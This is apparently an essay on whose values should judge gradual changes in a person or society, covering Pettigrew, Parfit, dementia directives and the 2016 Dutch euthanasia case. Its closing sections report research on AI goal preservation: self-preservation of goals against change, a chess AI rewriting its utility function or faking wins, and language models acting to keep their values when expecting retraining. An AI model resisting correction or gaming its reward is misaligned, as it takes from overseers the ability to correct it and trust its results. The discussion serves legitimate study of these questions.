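# Whose values should judge a gradual transformation: the first, the last or the selves in between

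## Three standpoints from which a long change can be judged

People's values change over their lives, and a society's values change over generations. Most of these changes are small, but together they can lead a person, or the whole of humanity, to values that the people at the start would have abhorred and the people at the end hold with full conviction. Anyone judging whether such a change was for the better has to use some set of values, and the available values are the ones that changed.

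Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, frames the problem as one about decisions. According to both common sense and the standard theory of rational choice, people should choose based on what they believe and what they value. But this doesn't make clear how someone should choose if her values will be different when the results arrive. She might use her present, past or future values, or some mixture. One of Pettigrew's examples is Giang, who values seriousness in everything, including books, films, careers and conversation. He does not want to lose this preference, but he would like to let in a little more frivolity. He feels sure that if he spends time with his friend Gail, who seems to him to strike the right balance, his preferences will gradually come to match hers.

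Pettigrew's story ends there, but suppose Giang keeps changing. After becoming like Gail, he finds he would enjoy being a little more lighthearted still, and he starts spending time with a merrier crowd. Some years later, he can't take anything seriously, including his former self. The first Giang would have been appalled, but the last thinks the whole change went very well.

Humanity can change in the same way. A generation that prizes privacy might let the police put cameras in the streets because it also wants to be safe. Its grandchildren, who grow up under the cameras and think little of them, might accept recording inside the home in exchange for better medical care. Their grandchildren might see the wish to be unobserved as faintly shameful. Real shifts like this have several sources. *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change* (Nickel, 2025) starts from an older account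 by the philosopher Nicholas Rescher, in which societies acquire some values, abandon others and redistribute values among their members, with technology as one of the causes.

### Three stages, three verdicts

The *initial standpoint* consists of the values people hold before the transformation begins, and the *final standpoint* consists of the values they hold once it is complete. From the *stepwise standpoint*, people at each stage judge only the next stage, by the values they hold at the time, and nobody judges the whole transformation. In all three cases, approval carries little weight if the judge has no idea what she is approving, so *endorsement* here means approval by someone who understands what the change involves.

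Giang gradually changes from serious to balanced to frivolous. The serious Giang approves of the balanced one but rejects the frivolous one. The balanced Giang approves of the frivolous one, who approves of everything that led to him.

| Standpoint | Step from A to B | Step from B to C | Whole change from A to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial (A judges throughout) | approves | rejects | rejects |
| Stepwise (each self judges the next) | A approves | B approves | no verdict |
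| Final (C judges throughout) | approves | approves | approves |

The history is the same in every row. It began well and then went wrong by A's values, but went well throughout by C's. The two approvals in the middle row don't add up to approval of the whole change, because no self in that row compares C with A. The middle row also differs from the bottom one in a way that is easy to miss in this example. If C bitterly regretted the change, the bottom row would become a rejection, but the middle row would stay the same.

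Some invented numbers show why approval of each step does not amount to approval of the whole change. On a scale of frivolity, A is at 0, B at 3 and C at 6. Each Giang would like to be two points more frivolous than he is, and approves of a move if it brings him nearer to that ideal. The distances from each self's ideal are as follows.

| Judge | Distance to A (at 0) | Distance to B (at 3) | Distance to C (at 6) |
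|---|---|---|---|
| A, whose ideal is 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| B, whose ideal is 5 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| C, whose ideal is 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

A prefers B to staying put, but prefers staying put to C. B prefers C to staying put, and C regards both changes as improvements. None of them is confused or inconsistent. Each Giang wants a modest change of two points, measured from where he is at the time. Smaller steps would only delay the result. If each step took Giang exactly to the ideal he held when he took it, the third would still leave him at 6, further from A's ideal than if he had never started.

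The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity and Ethics* (2005) recounts Thomas Reid's eighteenth-century example of the same pattern in memory. An old general remembers capturing an enemy standard as a young officer, and the officer, as he captured it, remembered stealing apples as a boy, but the general no longer remembers the apples. Parfit's *Personal Identity* (1971) builds a general distinction on cases of this kind. *Psychological connectedness* consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. It is not transitive, because X can be linked to Y and Y to Z without X being linked to Z. *Psychological continuity* requires only an overlapping chain of such links, so it is transitive. Parfit imagined beings that reproduce by dividing, and followed one of them, A, down to a remote descendant, B+30. An unbroken chain joins the two, yet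 A may be as distant from B+30 as a man is from his great-great-grandson.

Endorsement, like connectedness, is not transitive. A looser relation, "reachable from A by steps each of which somebody endorsed", is transitive, as continuity is. C is reachable from A in this sense, but A may still detest C, because the relation only requires that a path of endorsed steps exists.

### What the pattern of approvals leaves open

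Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) formalized the problem in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, a study of AI systems that can alter what their users want. They write θ for a person's state of mind at a given time and R<sub>θ</sub> for the scores that someone in that state gives to events. The scores over a whole history can then be totaled in several ways. Summing R<sub>θ₀</sub> over every moment scores everything by the first state of mind, summing R<sub>θ_H</sub> scores everything by the last, and summing R<sub>θ_t</sub> scores each moment by the state of mind at that moment. This last total resembles the stepwise standpoint, except that later satisfaction can offset an earlier objection.

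Carroll and colleagues give the example of Bob, whom an AI system can either expose to conspiracy theories or leave alone. Bob now wants never to see such material, even if he comes to believe it. If he did come to believe it, he would want always to see it, even if he later stopped believing. No policy scores best by both sets of values, a situation they call *normatively ambiguous*. The moment-by-moment total falls by 100 points at the first exposure and rises by 100 at each later one, so converting Bob yields a net gain by the third exposure.

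Most readers will side with the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues point out that a different story with the same mathematics can make the influence look desirable, and conclude that the formal structure alone may not identify the right standard. The same holds for the endorsement table. Suppose A is a bitter man who would like to bear slightly fewer grudges, and C is a man who forgives nearly everyone, which A considers spineless. The approvals and rejections are the same as before, but many people will now side with C. Their judgment must depend on something other than the pattern of approvals, presumably a view about which values are better.

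Each standpoint also has its own problems. If Bob had started out as a conspiracy theorist, judging from his initial standpoint would mean keeping him one. The final standpoint lets whoever controls the change do anything, as long as the last self ends up content. Its advice may also be unstable, because the final self may regret whichever option was chosen. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who could write a novel that meets her present literary standards. Writing it would raise her standards, and she would then wish that she had never bothered. If she does not write it, she will keep her present standards and wish that she had.

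Pettigrew proposes combining the standpoints in a weighted average of the values of a person's different selves. In Giang's case, the result depends on the weights. If all three selves count equally, the distances add up to 15 for A, 8 for B and 7 for C, so he should go on to C. If A's view counts twice, the totals become 17, 9 and 11, so he should stop at B. Both calculations also assume that C's values should count, even though C will never exist if Giang stops at B. Carroll and colleagues instead allow a policy only if every possible self likes it at least as well as inaction. That rule lets Giang move to B, which all three selves prefer to A, but then bars the move to C that B wants. In Bob's case, it permits only inaction.

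### Identity, value and authority

Someone who says "I'm still me, I like who I've become, and it was my life to change" is making three separate claims that people easily confuse: that the later being is the same individual, that the outcome is good, and that the decision was theirs to make.

Giang clearly remains the same person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a psychological criterion, on which a later person is the same as an earlier one if overlapping chains of memory, intention, belief and character connect the two uniquely, and a biological criterion, which requires the continuity of the living organism. C meets both. But a person can become cruel or wise and still be the same person, so knowing that C is Giang gives no reason to think that C lives well. Identity is also symmetrical. If C is the same person as A, then A is the same person as C, so their identity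 cannot favour the values of either.

Another argument comes from Parfit's *Personal Identity*, which ends its series of imaginary creatures with beings that have everlasting bodies and slowly changing minds, and whose direct psychological links reach only a limited distance in time. Parfit holds that such a being can choose to say of the remote past either "I did that" or "an earlier self did that", and that neither is a mistake. If he is right, a verdict on the outcome that depends on identity depends on a choice of words. Those who believe that identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact will reject this argument, but the point about symmetry still counts against their view.

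Philosophers disagree about whether identity matters to ethics. In *Can Views on Personal Identity Be Neutral about Ethics?*, Gurba (2023) reports that Eric Olson and David Shoemaker think it is irrelevant to moral responsibility and self-concern, and argues against them that any view of our identity over time has ethical implications. Even if Gurba is right, identity and value can remain separate questions. Identity might help settle what a later self owes for an earlier self's promises without settling which self has the better values.

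The right to make a choice is also separate from the value of that choice. An adult may be entitled to take a job that will make her miserable, and a wiser neighbour is not entitled to stop her. Pettigrew later summarised his theory in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate. He treats a person as a collective of selves in which the current self has the power to decide and eventually passes it on. He argues that the current self must still give some weight to future selves, because its choices affect them, and perhaps to past selves whose sacrifices put it where it is. He admits that the theory does not specify how much weight.

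### From one life to humanity

Pettigrew notes in the same post that societies also face this problem when they try to shape humanity's far future. Much of the structure carries over. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, compared a person's survival with a nation's, which consists only of continuities such as those of a people and a political system. It may be unclear whether the same nation survived the Norman Conquest, but once historians know how far these continuities weakened, they have nothing more to find out about its survival. Parfit thought that one could divide a life into successive selves much as historians divide England's past into Anglo-Saxon, medieval and post-imperial periods. Power passes from one generation to the next roughly as it does between Pettigrew's selves. A society, like a person, can also make a *transformative choice*, one that changes the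 values by which its result will be judged. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, expects radical human enhancement to be such a choice for both.

The comparison fails in two places. First, the later "selves" of humanity are other people. When Giang gives something up for the sake of the man he will be, most of us think he is compensated, because he will be the one who benefits. A generation that makes a sacrifice for its great-grandchildren gets no such compensation, and many people who accept such trade-offs within a life reject them between lives. Parfit observes that most of us think our children are neither bound by our commitments nor responsible for all we do. That makes the first generation's claim to govern the last weaker than A's claim over C. The last generation's approval is also less of an answer to the first, since the people who approve of the change are not the ones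 who bore its burdens. Parfit himself warned against pressing the parallel too hard, since two relations can share a form and still differ morally because of their content.

The second difference is that no single agent chooses the change. Giang decides whether to see Gail, but in the privacy example people chose safer streets and better medicine, and their attitude to privacy changed as a side effect. When we say "the first generation approves of B", we may mean only a narrow majority, or nobody may ever have asked them. This is a particular problem for the stepwise standpoint, which is attractive in a single life because somebody agreed to every step.

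A society can build the stepwise standpoint into its institutions. *Tremmel Research Highlights* summarises an argument that very rigid constitutions are incompatible with justice between generations, and that reform commissions at fixed intervals would give each generation of citizens a say. Such commissions would have the same gap as the stepwise standpoint unless each compared its proposals with the founders' values as well as with the constitution it was revising.

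Two further proposals would avoid choosing between the first, last and intermediate selves as judge. One lets an idealized self decide, meaning the person or people as they would be with full information and after long reflection. The other relies on moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. On this proposal, a stage of the history has authority only to the extent that its values are correct. Carroll and colleagues class idealizing proposals with those that judge a whole history by one "privileged" set of values, and object that picking the privileged set is itself a normative choice. Whoever picks it does so at some stage of the history, using the values of that stage.

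## Binding a later self: Parfit's Russian nobleman and the dementia directive

People who expect their values to change can sign contracts, hand control to someone else or extract promises, so that later decisions still follow the values they hold now. Odysseus did this when he had his crew tie him to the mast. Patients do it when they sign an *advance directive*, a document setting out how doctors should treat them if they can no longer decide for themselves. In both examples the later self is in a poor state to make the decision. It is less clear why an earlier self should prevail over a later one who is of sound mind.

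### The young socialist and his wife

In the same 1973 essay that compared selves with nations, Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. A socialist, he means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically, and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise to refuse consent if he ever changes his mind. He regards his ideals as essential to him, and if he loses them, he wants her to think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his later self. Years afterwards, now middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to consent to revoking the document and says he releases her from her promise. Parfit used the example again in *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

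Normally the husband could release his wife from her promise. If a friend promises to drive you to the airport and you decide to take the train, you can tell her not to bother. Parfit thinks most of us believe this about every promise, whatever its content, as long as the person it was made to is of sound mind. A friend who has promised never to give you cigarettes can keep refusing when you beg, but only because addiction clouds your judgment. The husband's judgment is sound, so if his wife still feels bound, she must think that in some sense he is not the man she made the promise to. Her promise would then be like one made to a friend, now dead, to help his children, because the only person who could release her is gone.

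If the later man does count as a different self, the promise becomes harder to escape. But Parfit points out that someone who promises on behalf of all his later selves invites the reply that he can bind only his present self. By the same reasoning, the young man has no obvious right to give away a later self's land. He needs the older man to be a different person, so that the older man can't release the wife from her promise, and also the same person, so that the land is the young man's to give. A defender might compare him to a father who leaves his estate to charity instead of to his son, but this works only if the young man comes into the land while he is still a socialist, because the father owns his estate and the young man signs before he has inherited anything.

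The older man can reply that he and the young man are the same person, and that he is revising a plan, as he has done many times before. Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, raises a related objection to "resolute choice", a theory that tells people to choose the plan they now most prefer and then follow it exactly. Under this theory, as soon as someone could plan his whole life, he would have to follow that plan until he died, whatever he came to want. Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so much control. The nobleman bound himself on only one matter, but he can still ask why he may not revise that plan when he has revised many others.

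The young man would answer that he foresaw this change and recognized it as corruption. He might be right. If the older man says that peasants who received land in the next province soon lost it to moneylenders, he is giving a reason the younger man would have had to consider. Having grown used to the big house is not such a reason. But even if that is all he can say, he is a competent adult, and we usually let competent adults act on bad reasons.

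Pettigrew's own example of binding is more ordinary. At 1 p.m. he wants to spend five minutes on social media. He would rather stay off it altogether than spend thirty minutes there, but he knows that once he logs on he will want the thirty. An app that logs him off after five minutes solves the problem. By 1:31 he will again think that five minutes would have been best, so his selves before and after the temptation agree, and only the one in between disagrees. The nobleman has no later self who agrees with his first, because his ideals fade and don't come back. Pettigrew observes that we are more willing to favour the earlier preferences when a change is short-lived than when it lasts.

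Even the app raises what Pettigrew calls the *binding problem*. Many theorists of autonomy, the capacity to direct one's own life, hold that removing an option someone would have chosen reduces his autonomy. If each self has its own autonomy, the app reduces the autonomy of the self who is logged on. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person, he may still be autonomous, because he has chosen a course that he will largely approve of. Pettigrew offers no solution. Letting the whole person decide hardly helps in the nobleman's case, since the two halves of his life disagree, and Pettigrew's weighted average would again depend on the weights.

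### Margo's directive

In medical cases, the later self has often lost some abilities. Andrew Firlik, then a medical student, wrote about Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who read her mystery novel in no apparent order and didn't seem to remember people's names. He thought her one of the happiest people he had ever known. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin asks us to imagine that years earlier, while fully competent, Margo had signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she developed dementia. Suppose she now has pneumonia that antibiotics would cure.

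Dworkin thinks that doctors should follow the directive, both out of respect for Margo's autonomy and for her own good. He makes the argument from autonomy in an earlier essay, *Autonomy and the Demented Self* (Dworkin 1986), which asks why we ever respect choices that are bad for the person who makes them. He answers that autonomy allows people to shape their lives around their own convictions. The fact that people usually know their own interests best is not enough, he thinks, because we also let them do what they themselves consider bad for them, such as smoke. Someone with serious dementia can no longer shape her life around her convictions, so her present choices lack the authority of autonomous ones, though others must still act in her best interests. But Margo could still do so when she signed the directive, and deciding how her life should end was part of shaping it. Dworkin calls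 the authority of such earlier decisions *precedent autonomy*.

Dworkin tests the idea on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood transfusions, but pleads for one when he needs it to live. If the man is competent when he pleads, Dworkin would give him the blood, even if everyone were sure that he would be appalled the next day. If the accident has deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering, Dworkin would withhold it. The man signs, pleads and would later regret the transfusion in both versions, so the difference lies in whether he was competent to change his mind when he pleaded. On this account, a past decision binds unless the person revoked it while competent.

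By that rule, the nobleman's wife should release her husband. The two arguments also rely on opposite views of identity. Parfit's supports the earlier self by dividing a life in two, while Dworkin's assumes that a person survives even the most serious dementia. Otherwise Margo's directive would be one person's instruction about another's medical care, and Dworkin accepts that many of his conclusions would then fail. Someone who wants both the young socialist and the earlier Margo to win therefore can't simply combine the two arguments.

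The argument from Margo's own good depends on a distinction between two kinds of interest, which Franklin-Hall (2024) details in *Remaining True to Ourselves*. *Experiential interests* are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. *Critical interests* are in things that make a life genuinely better, such as achievement, close relationships or living up to an ideal, and they depend partly on the person's own convictions. Margo has an experiential interest in enjoying her novel. If she used to think that years of dementia would spoil the life she had made, she also has a critical interest in avoiding them. Dworkin holds that a person who no longer has any view of her life as a whole has not replaced her old view, so we should go by the old one. But Margo's critical interest in dying does not necessarily outweigh her enjoyment. Franklin-Hall objects that Dworkin seems to rank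 critical interests above experiential ones in every case, even though a tiny gain in critical interests could hardly justify intense and prolonged pain.

Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, denies that the patient's earlier view still matters. As Franklin-Hall reports, she holds that patients' interests depend on their present capacities, and that it is "nonsense" to claim that dignity or privacy affects the welfare of many severely impaired patients. If she is right, the woman who signed the directive no longer has a stake, and the woman who exists now would benefit from the antibiotics. Dresser also warns that people may be bad at predicting what life with dementia will be like. Firlik had expected such a life to be much worse than Margo's turned out to be. Franklin-Hall challenges Dresser's main claim with the example of an author whose dementia has made her forget her last book. He thinks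 it plausible that someone who destroys the manuscript harms her, although she will never notice.

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), Jaworska instead disputes Dworkin's account of what patients have lost. On her view, a person values something if they can say what is good about it and think it would be a mistake to stop valuing it, even if they have no view of their life as a whole. Many patients in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease can still value things this way, and Jaworska thinks that as long as they can, we should treat them like anyone else whose values have changed. This means setting aside Margo's directive if she still values her reading.

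One of Jaworska's cases reverses Margo's. Mr O'Connor was a deeply religious man who thought it unacceptable to withhold life-saving treatment for any reason. His faith faded as the disease weakened his reasoning, and he now says he is ready to die as he grieves for his wife. Anyone who would let Margo die because her earlier values take priority should presumably insist on keeping Mr O'Connor alive.

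### The Dutch case of 2016

In April 2016, a geriatrician in a nursing home in The Hague ended the life of a 74-year-old woman with advanced Alzheimer's disease, relying on a directive the woman had written. Buijsen (2022) recounts the case in *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands*. The woman's mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia, and the woman was determined to avoid the same fate. Shortly after her own diagnosis, she asked for euthanasia at a time when she was "still somewhat competent" and could no longer live at home with her husband. In January 2015 she changed this to "when I consider the time right". She often said at home that she wanted to die, but not yet. When the geriatrician asked her in the nursing home whether she wanted to die, she replied several times with something like "not now, it has not gotten that bad yet".

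Margo was happy, but Pans (2022), in a talk for doctors, describes this woman as confused, angry, anxious and often in tears, although one doctor who saw her found her cheerful. The geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee. When the woman woke during the injection and tried to sit up, her family held her down while the doctor finished.

The official review committee found that the doctor had broken the rules, because the two versions of the directive conflicted and because she should have stopped when the patient moved. A disciplinary board reprimanded her, and an appeal board reduced the reprimand to a warning. Prosecutors then brought the first criminal case against a doctor under the euthanasia law of 2002. After the district court acquitted her of murder in 2019, the procurator general took both the criminal and the disciplinary case to the Supreme Court "in the interest of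 the law". Under this procedure, the court clarifies the law without further consequences for the doctor, as Asscher and van de Vathorst (2020) explain in *Supreme Court rules on the first prosecution of a Dutch doctor since*.

According to a letter to parliament from the Dutch government (2020), the central questions before the court were whether the patient must orally confirm a written request for euthanasia, and whether the doctor must always tell her when and how she will die. In April 2020, the Dutch Supreme Court (2020) held that a doctor may grant such a request from a patient who can no longer form or express a will, if the doctor meets every requirement of the euthanasia law. The directive must specifically ask for euthanasia in advanced dementia, but the doctor may interpret it in the light of the patient's intentions as well as its wording. The patient must also face unbearable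 suffering with no prospect of improvement, and the doctor has reason to consult two independent physicians instead of one. The court upheld the acquittal and set aside the decision to issue a warning, although in such proceedings the lower decision still applies to the parties (Dutch Supreme Court, *Physician permitted to grant a written request for euthanasia from individuals suffering*, 2020).

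The review committees (Regionale Toetsingscommissies Euthanasie) then revised their guidance for doctors in *Inlegvel EuthanasieCode 2018*. Under the new guidance, a patient's objection can revoke the directive only while she can still express her will. After that, the doctor must treat what she says as evidence about her present condition. The doctor need not ask whether she wants to die. But even if she is now in the situation she described, euthanasia is allowed only if the doctor establishes that she is actually suffering unbearably.

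The rule about objections closely follows Dworkin's idea of precedent autonomy. The rule about suffering protects the later self on the basis of her condition, even if not her wishes. A Dutch doctor could not have performed euthanasia on the contented Margo, whatever she had signed. Her imagined directive only refused treatment, which is a separate legal matter. The ruling also does not require any doctor to act, and euthanasia based on a written dementia directive is rare. Buijsen counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia from 2012 to 2019, only 14 of them based on a written directive.

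The first disciplinary board had taken the later self more seriously, holding that a patient with dementia keeps the right to control her own life and may refuse euthanasia. Buijsen criticizes the Supreme Court for never mentioning fundamental rights. He also argues that the law applies to patients "no longer capable of expressing" their will, which, read literally, describes only someone in a deep coma, whereas this woman could still say "not now".

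Her phrase "when I consider the time right" may have been an instruction to ask her later self. The district court thought this reading would make the directive pointless, since it would merely announce a request that she might make one day. But that may be all she wanted it to do. An earlier self can leave a decision to later ones, and whoever enforces its wishes has to find out first whether it did.

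### Losing a value and revising it

Franklin-Hall sets aside matters of life and death, because he thinks the stakes can distort our judgment, and begins with smaller ones. Mr Amato, who has Alzheimer's disease, walks around his care home half-dressed and doesn't mind, though he used to consider privacy essential to dignity. Ms Bell, who also has dementia, happily gives away heirlooms she once wanted to keep in the family. Franklin-Hall argues that their former values can still affect their present welfare, because they may never have revised those values.

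When healthy people change their values, Franklin-Hall says, we go by the new ones because values are a kind of judgment, and a later judgment replaces an earlier one. Weighing the old values against the new would ignore the fact that the person had made up her mind. This reason doesn't apply when someone can no longer understand and appreciate why she held the old value. Franklin-Hall calls a person *answerable* for a change of values if it makes sense to ask her why she changed her mind. Don, who meant to remain a bachelor and is now a delighted husband and father, is answerable because he can still see what appealed to him about his old outlook, even though he finds it alien. Mr Amato may remember what the word "privacy" means and yet be unable to feel any of his old concern for it. In that case, his loss of concern is an effect of the disease rather than a change of mind.

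This test applies to one value at a time, whereas Dworkin and Jaworska ask whether the patient's present outlook as a whole still has authority. Franklin-Hall points out an odd consequence of their approach. Suppose that at 85 Ms Bell no longer cares about the heirlooms but still cares about other things, and that at 88 she no longer cares, in Jaworska's sense, about anything. On Jaworska's account, her old wish has no weight at 85 but regains it at 88. On Franklin-Hall's account, the wish has weight throughout, and so does the pleasure she takes in giving things away.

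Where the two conflict, Franklin-Hall suggests imagining the person as she was just before the illness, watching her present life with sympathy for her present concerns. He would also discount old values that rested on mistaken predictions. This might help the contented Margo, if the woman who signed the directive never pictured anyone with dementia being so happy. But the imagined judge is still the earlier self with better information, and the later Margo can't review the earlier one's reasons in return. Franklin-Hall also leaves aside the right to decide, so even if Margo has a lasting interest in dying, it does not follow that anyone may withhold the antibiotics.

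### First, or more capable?

In the dementia cases, the earlier self is also the more capable one, so these cases cannot show whether its authority comes from being earlier or from being more capable. The Jehovah's Witness case can separate the two explanations. The first two verdicts below are Dworkin's, and the third is for a new variation.

| What happens | More capable self | Whose decision stands |
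|---|---|---|
| He signs while competent and objects while deranged | earlier | earlier |
| He signs while competent and objects while competent | neither | later |
| He signs while deranged and objects after recovering | later | later |

The earlier decision stands only in the rows where the later self has lost the capacity to reconsider it, so its authority can't come from being first. The nobleman belongs in the second row. His wife may still owe the young man something, because she gave him her word. But a judge who made no such promise would have no reason to prefer the young man's values to the older man's merely because he held them first.

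A later self who has gained capacities belongs in the third row, with the recovered patient or the child who has grown up. Franklin-Hall recalls an example of a six-year-old who decides he would like to ride a roller coaster on his fiftieth birthday. Nobody thinks the man has to ride it when he turns fifty. So the dementia directive is a poor model for anyone who wants to bind more capable successors. If capacity gives Margo's earlier self authority over her later one, then a later self who understands more than the earlier one should have authority over it.

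This conclusion has limits, because people can gain one ability while losing another. Someone's memory and reasoning might improve enormously while she loses the ability to feel grief. She may then judge almost everything better than her former self did, but be worse at judging whether to keep her promises to the dead. Franklin-Hall's test includes emotional appreciation as well as reasoning, so her earlier values would still count when deciding about those promises. Her greater capacity may also give her the right to decide even if she decides badly.

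The two selves may also disagree about whether a change was a gain. The older nobleman says he has become realistic, and the younger would have said he had lost his compassion. One partial check is to ask the older man what he used to see in socialism. If he can explain why the peasants' poverty once seemed intolerable, and can still feel some of its force, he has probably revised his view. If he can say only that he was young, he may have lost something.

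The same question applies to the last Giang, who cannot take anything seriously. If he still remembers what he found in serious books and conversation but now thinks he was missing out on a lot of fun, he has changed his mind, and the first Giang has no special authority to overrule him. But if he can no longer see what anyone could find in such books and conversation, the first Giang's view of seriousness still counts, however quick and funny the last Giang has become.

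## Gandhi and the murder pill: why an agent guards its present values

Suppose someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him want to kill people. Gandhi knows what the pill does, and he refuses it. Arbital's *Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default* explains that he expects a Gandhi who wants to murder people to go on to murder some, and he thinks that would be bad. The later Gandhi would be happy with the result, but the present Gandhi makes the decision. In erratio's *Gandhi, murder pills, and mental illness* (2010), the pill leaves all his other values unchanged.

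In the cases of Margo and the Russian nobleman, the change had already happened, and somebody had to choose between an earlier self and a later one. Gandhi decides before the change, when only the self with the old values exists. The two Gandhis are also equally competent, if we assume that the killer would be as clear-headed as the pacifist.

*Goal preservation* is an agent's tendency to protect its present goals from alteration. To derive it from the example, let U be the agent's current utility function, a rule that scores each possible outcome by how much the agent values it. The agent can keep U or replace it with another function, V. It predicts what its later self would do under each function and scores both futures by U. V affects the prediction but not the scoring. A later self that acts on U will usually bring about more of what U favours than one that acts on V, so the agent usually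 keeps U.

Suppose Gandhi scores an outcome as lives saved minus murders, and the pill would lead him to commit ten murders.

| Option | What happens | Score by his present values | Score by the wish to kill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse the pill | no murders | 0 | 0 |
| Take the pill | ten murders | −10 | +10 |
| Take the pill for a payment that saves 1,000 lives | ten murders, 1,000 lives saved | +990 | +10 |

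Without the payment, Gandhi should refuse the pill because refusing is better by his present values, even though accepting would be better by the wish to kill. With the payment, accepting is better by his present values too. In both cases he does whatever his present values rate highest, which usually means keeping them unless giving them up would serve them better. He should insist that the money goes to the charity before he takes the pill, since a man who wants to kill people might not hand it over.

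Many people would expect Gandhi to refuse anyway. In *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, he turns down even $1 million, though he would accept a much weaker pill for the same sum. Perhaps he thinks that no number of lives saved could make up for murders he commits himself. He would still be judging by his present values, but they would have to cover murders he would commit later, because a rule only against killing anyone right now doesn't forbid taking the pill.

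### The chess robot

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this reasoning to machines in *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008). He argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", or tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. His main example in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a talk based on that paper, is a robot that plays chess. If the robot can rewrite its own software, it has good reason to improve it, because a better algorithm will help it in all its future games. But a rewrite that slightly altered its goals could make it behave badly from then on, by its present standards. Omohundro therefore expects such a system to study itself closely before changing anything, to spell out its goals so that later versions will serve them, and to protect its utility function from tampering. Without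 that protection, an arsonist might persuade a book-loving system to burn books. According to *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess robot would resist even a harmless-looking change, such as being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

Omohundro allows three exceptions. A system might have a goal about its own utility function, such as maximizing how long the stored function equals zero, which it would achieve by changing the function. If the function takes up a lot of memory, the system might delete parts it never expects to use. And a system in a conflict might give itself a desire for revenge and show this to its opponent to make an attack less likely.

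The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes a similar argument for what he calls "goal-content integrity" in *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012). The argument applies only to final goals, the things an agent wants for their own sake. An agent will readily drop a subgoal when it finds a better way to get what it ultimately wants. Bostrom thinks keeping final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can copy itself or move to another body, because a copy with the same goals could keep pursuing them.

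His exceptions overlap with Omohundro's. An agent might change its goals to save storage, or adopt keeping its word as a final goal so that others will trust it. It might also change its goals to please or frustrate others who care what those goals are. An agent may also have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming someone motivated by compassion.

The argument doesn't require the goals to be sensible. Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on which final goals it could have, where intelligence means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains and pleasures except those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be an excellent planner. By Gandhi's reasoning, he would refuse a pill that cured him, because once cured he would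 accept mild pain on other days to avoid agony on Tuesdays, which he now thinks isn't worth doing.

### Three ways to value the future

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, formalized the argument and proved that it holds for only one of three kinds of agent. In their model, an agent chooses at each step both an action in the world and the utility function it will have at the next step. It scores each moment between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ for every step into the future.

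The three kinds of agent differ in which utility function they use to score the future and in how they predict their own behaviour. A *hedonistic* agent scores each future moment by the function it will have then. An *ignorant* agent scores every moment by its present function but predicts that it will keep acting as it does now, even if it modifies itself. A *realistic* agent also uses its present function, but correctly predicts how modifying itself would change its behaviour.

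Everitt and colleagues describe an AI that plays chess through a text interface and receives a reward for winning. It discovers a bug that lets it type in a new utility function that gives every situation the top score of 1. To see what each agent would do, suppose the AI would win 60% of its games if it kept its old goal, but only 5% after the rewrite, because every move would score the same. If γ is 0.9, successive games have weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10.

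| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of rewriting it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 6 | 10 | rewrites |
| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.5 | keeps |

The theorems generalize these results. A hedonistic agent can do no better than the rewrite, which guarantees the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ). An ignorant agent assigns the same value to an action whether or not the action also rewrites the agent, so it may damage itself by accident. A realistic agent may still make harmless changes, such as speeding up its code, but every version it actually becomes will act optimally by the original utility function.

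The hedonistic agent's sum closely resembles the moment-by-moment total from the case of Bob, in which converting him to conspiracy theories eventually produced a net gain. The realistic agent judges from the initial standpoint. Everitt and colleagues prefer the realistic agent, but they measure every agent's performance by its first utility function, so they admit that the realistic agent's success is "nearly tautological". A designer can use the theorem to work out which agents will protect their first goals, but not to show that those goals are the right standard.

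The result also has narrower limits. The model assumes that the agent knows what each rewrite will do. As Arbital notes, an agent may want stable preferences but lack the skill to alter itself without also altering its goals. The theorem also does not rule out the chess AI tampering with the chess program so that it reports false wins. Most importantly here, the model assumes that nothing the agent observes depends on whether it has rewritten itself. This excludes Gandhi's payment, as well as partners or enemies who would treat the agent differently once its goals had changed.

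In experiments, some language models have acted to keep their present values when they expected further training to change them, though others have not, and the results vary with the test.

### When giving up a goal serves it

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Strong Orthogonality Thesis*, examine the situations that this model leaves out. They agree that a rational AI should change its utility function only if it expects the change to serve its current one better. They argue that adopting a new goal may serve the old goal better than only acting as if it had changed, because other agents may respond to the goal itself.

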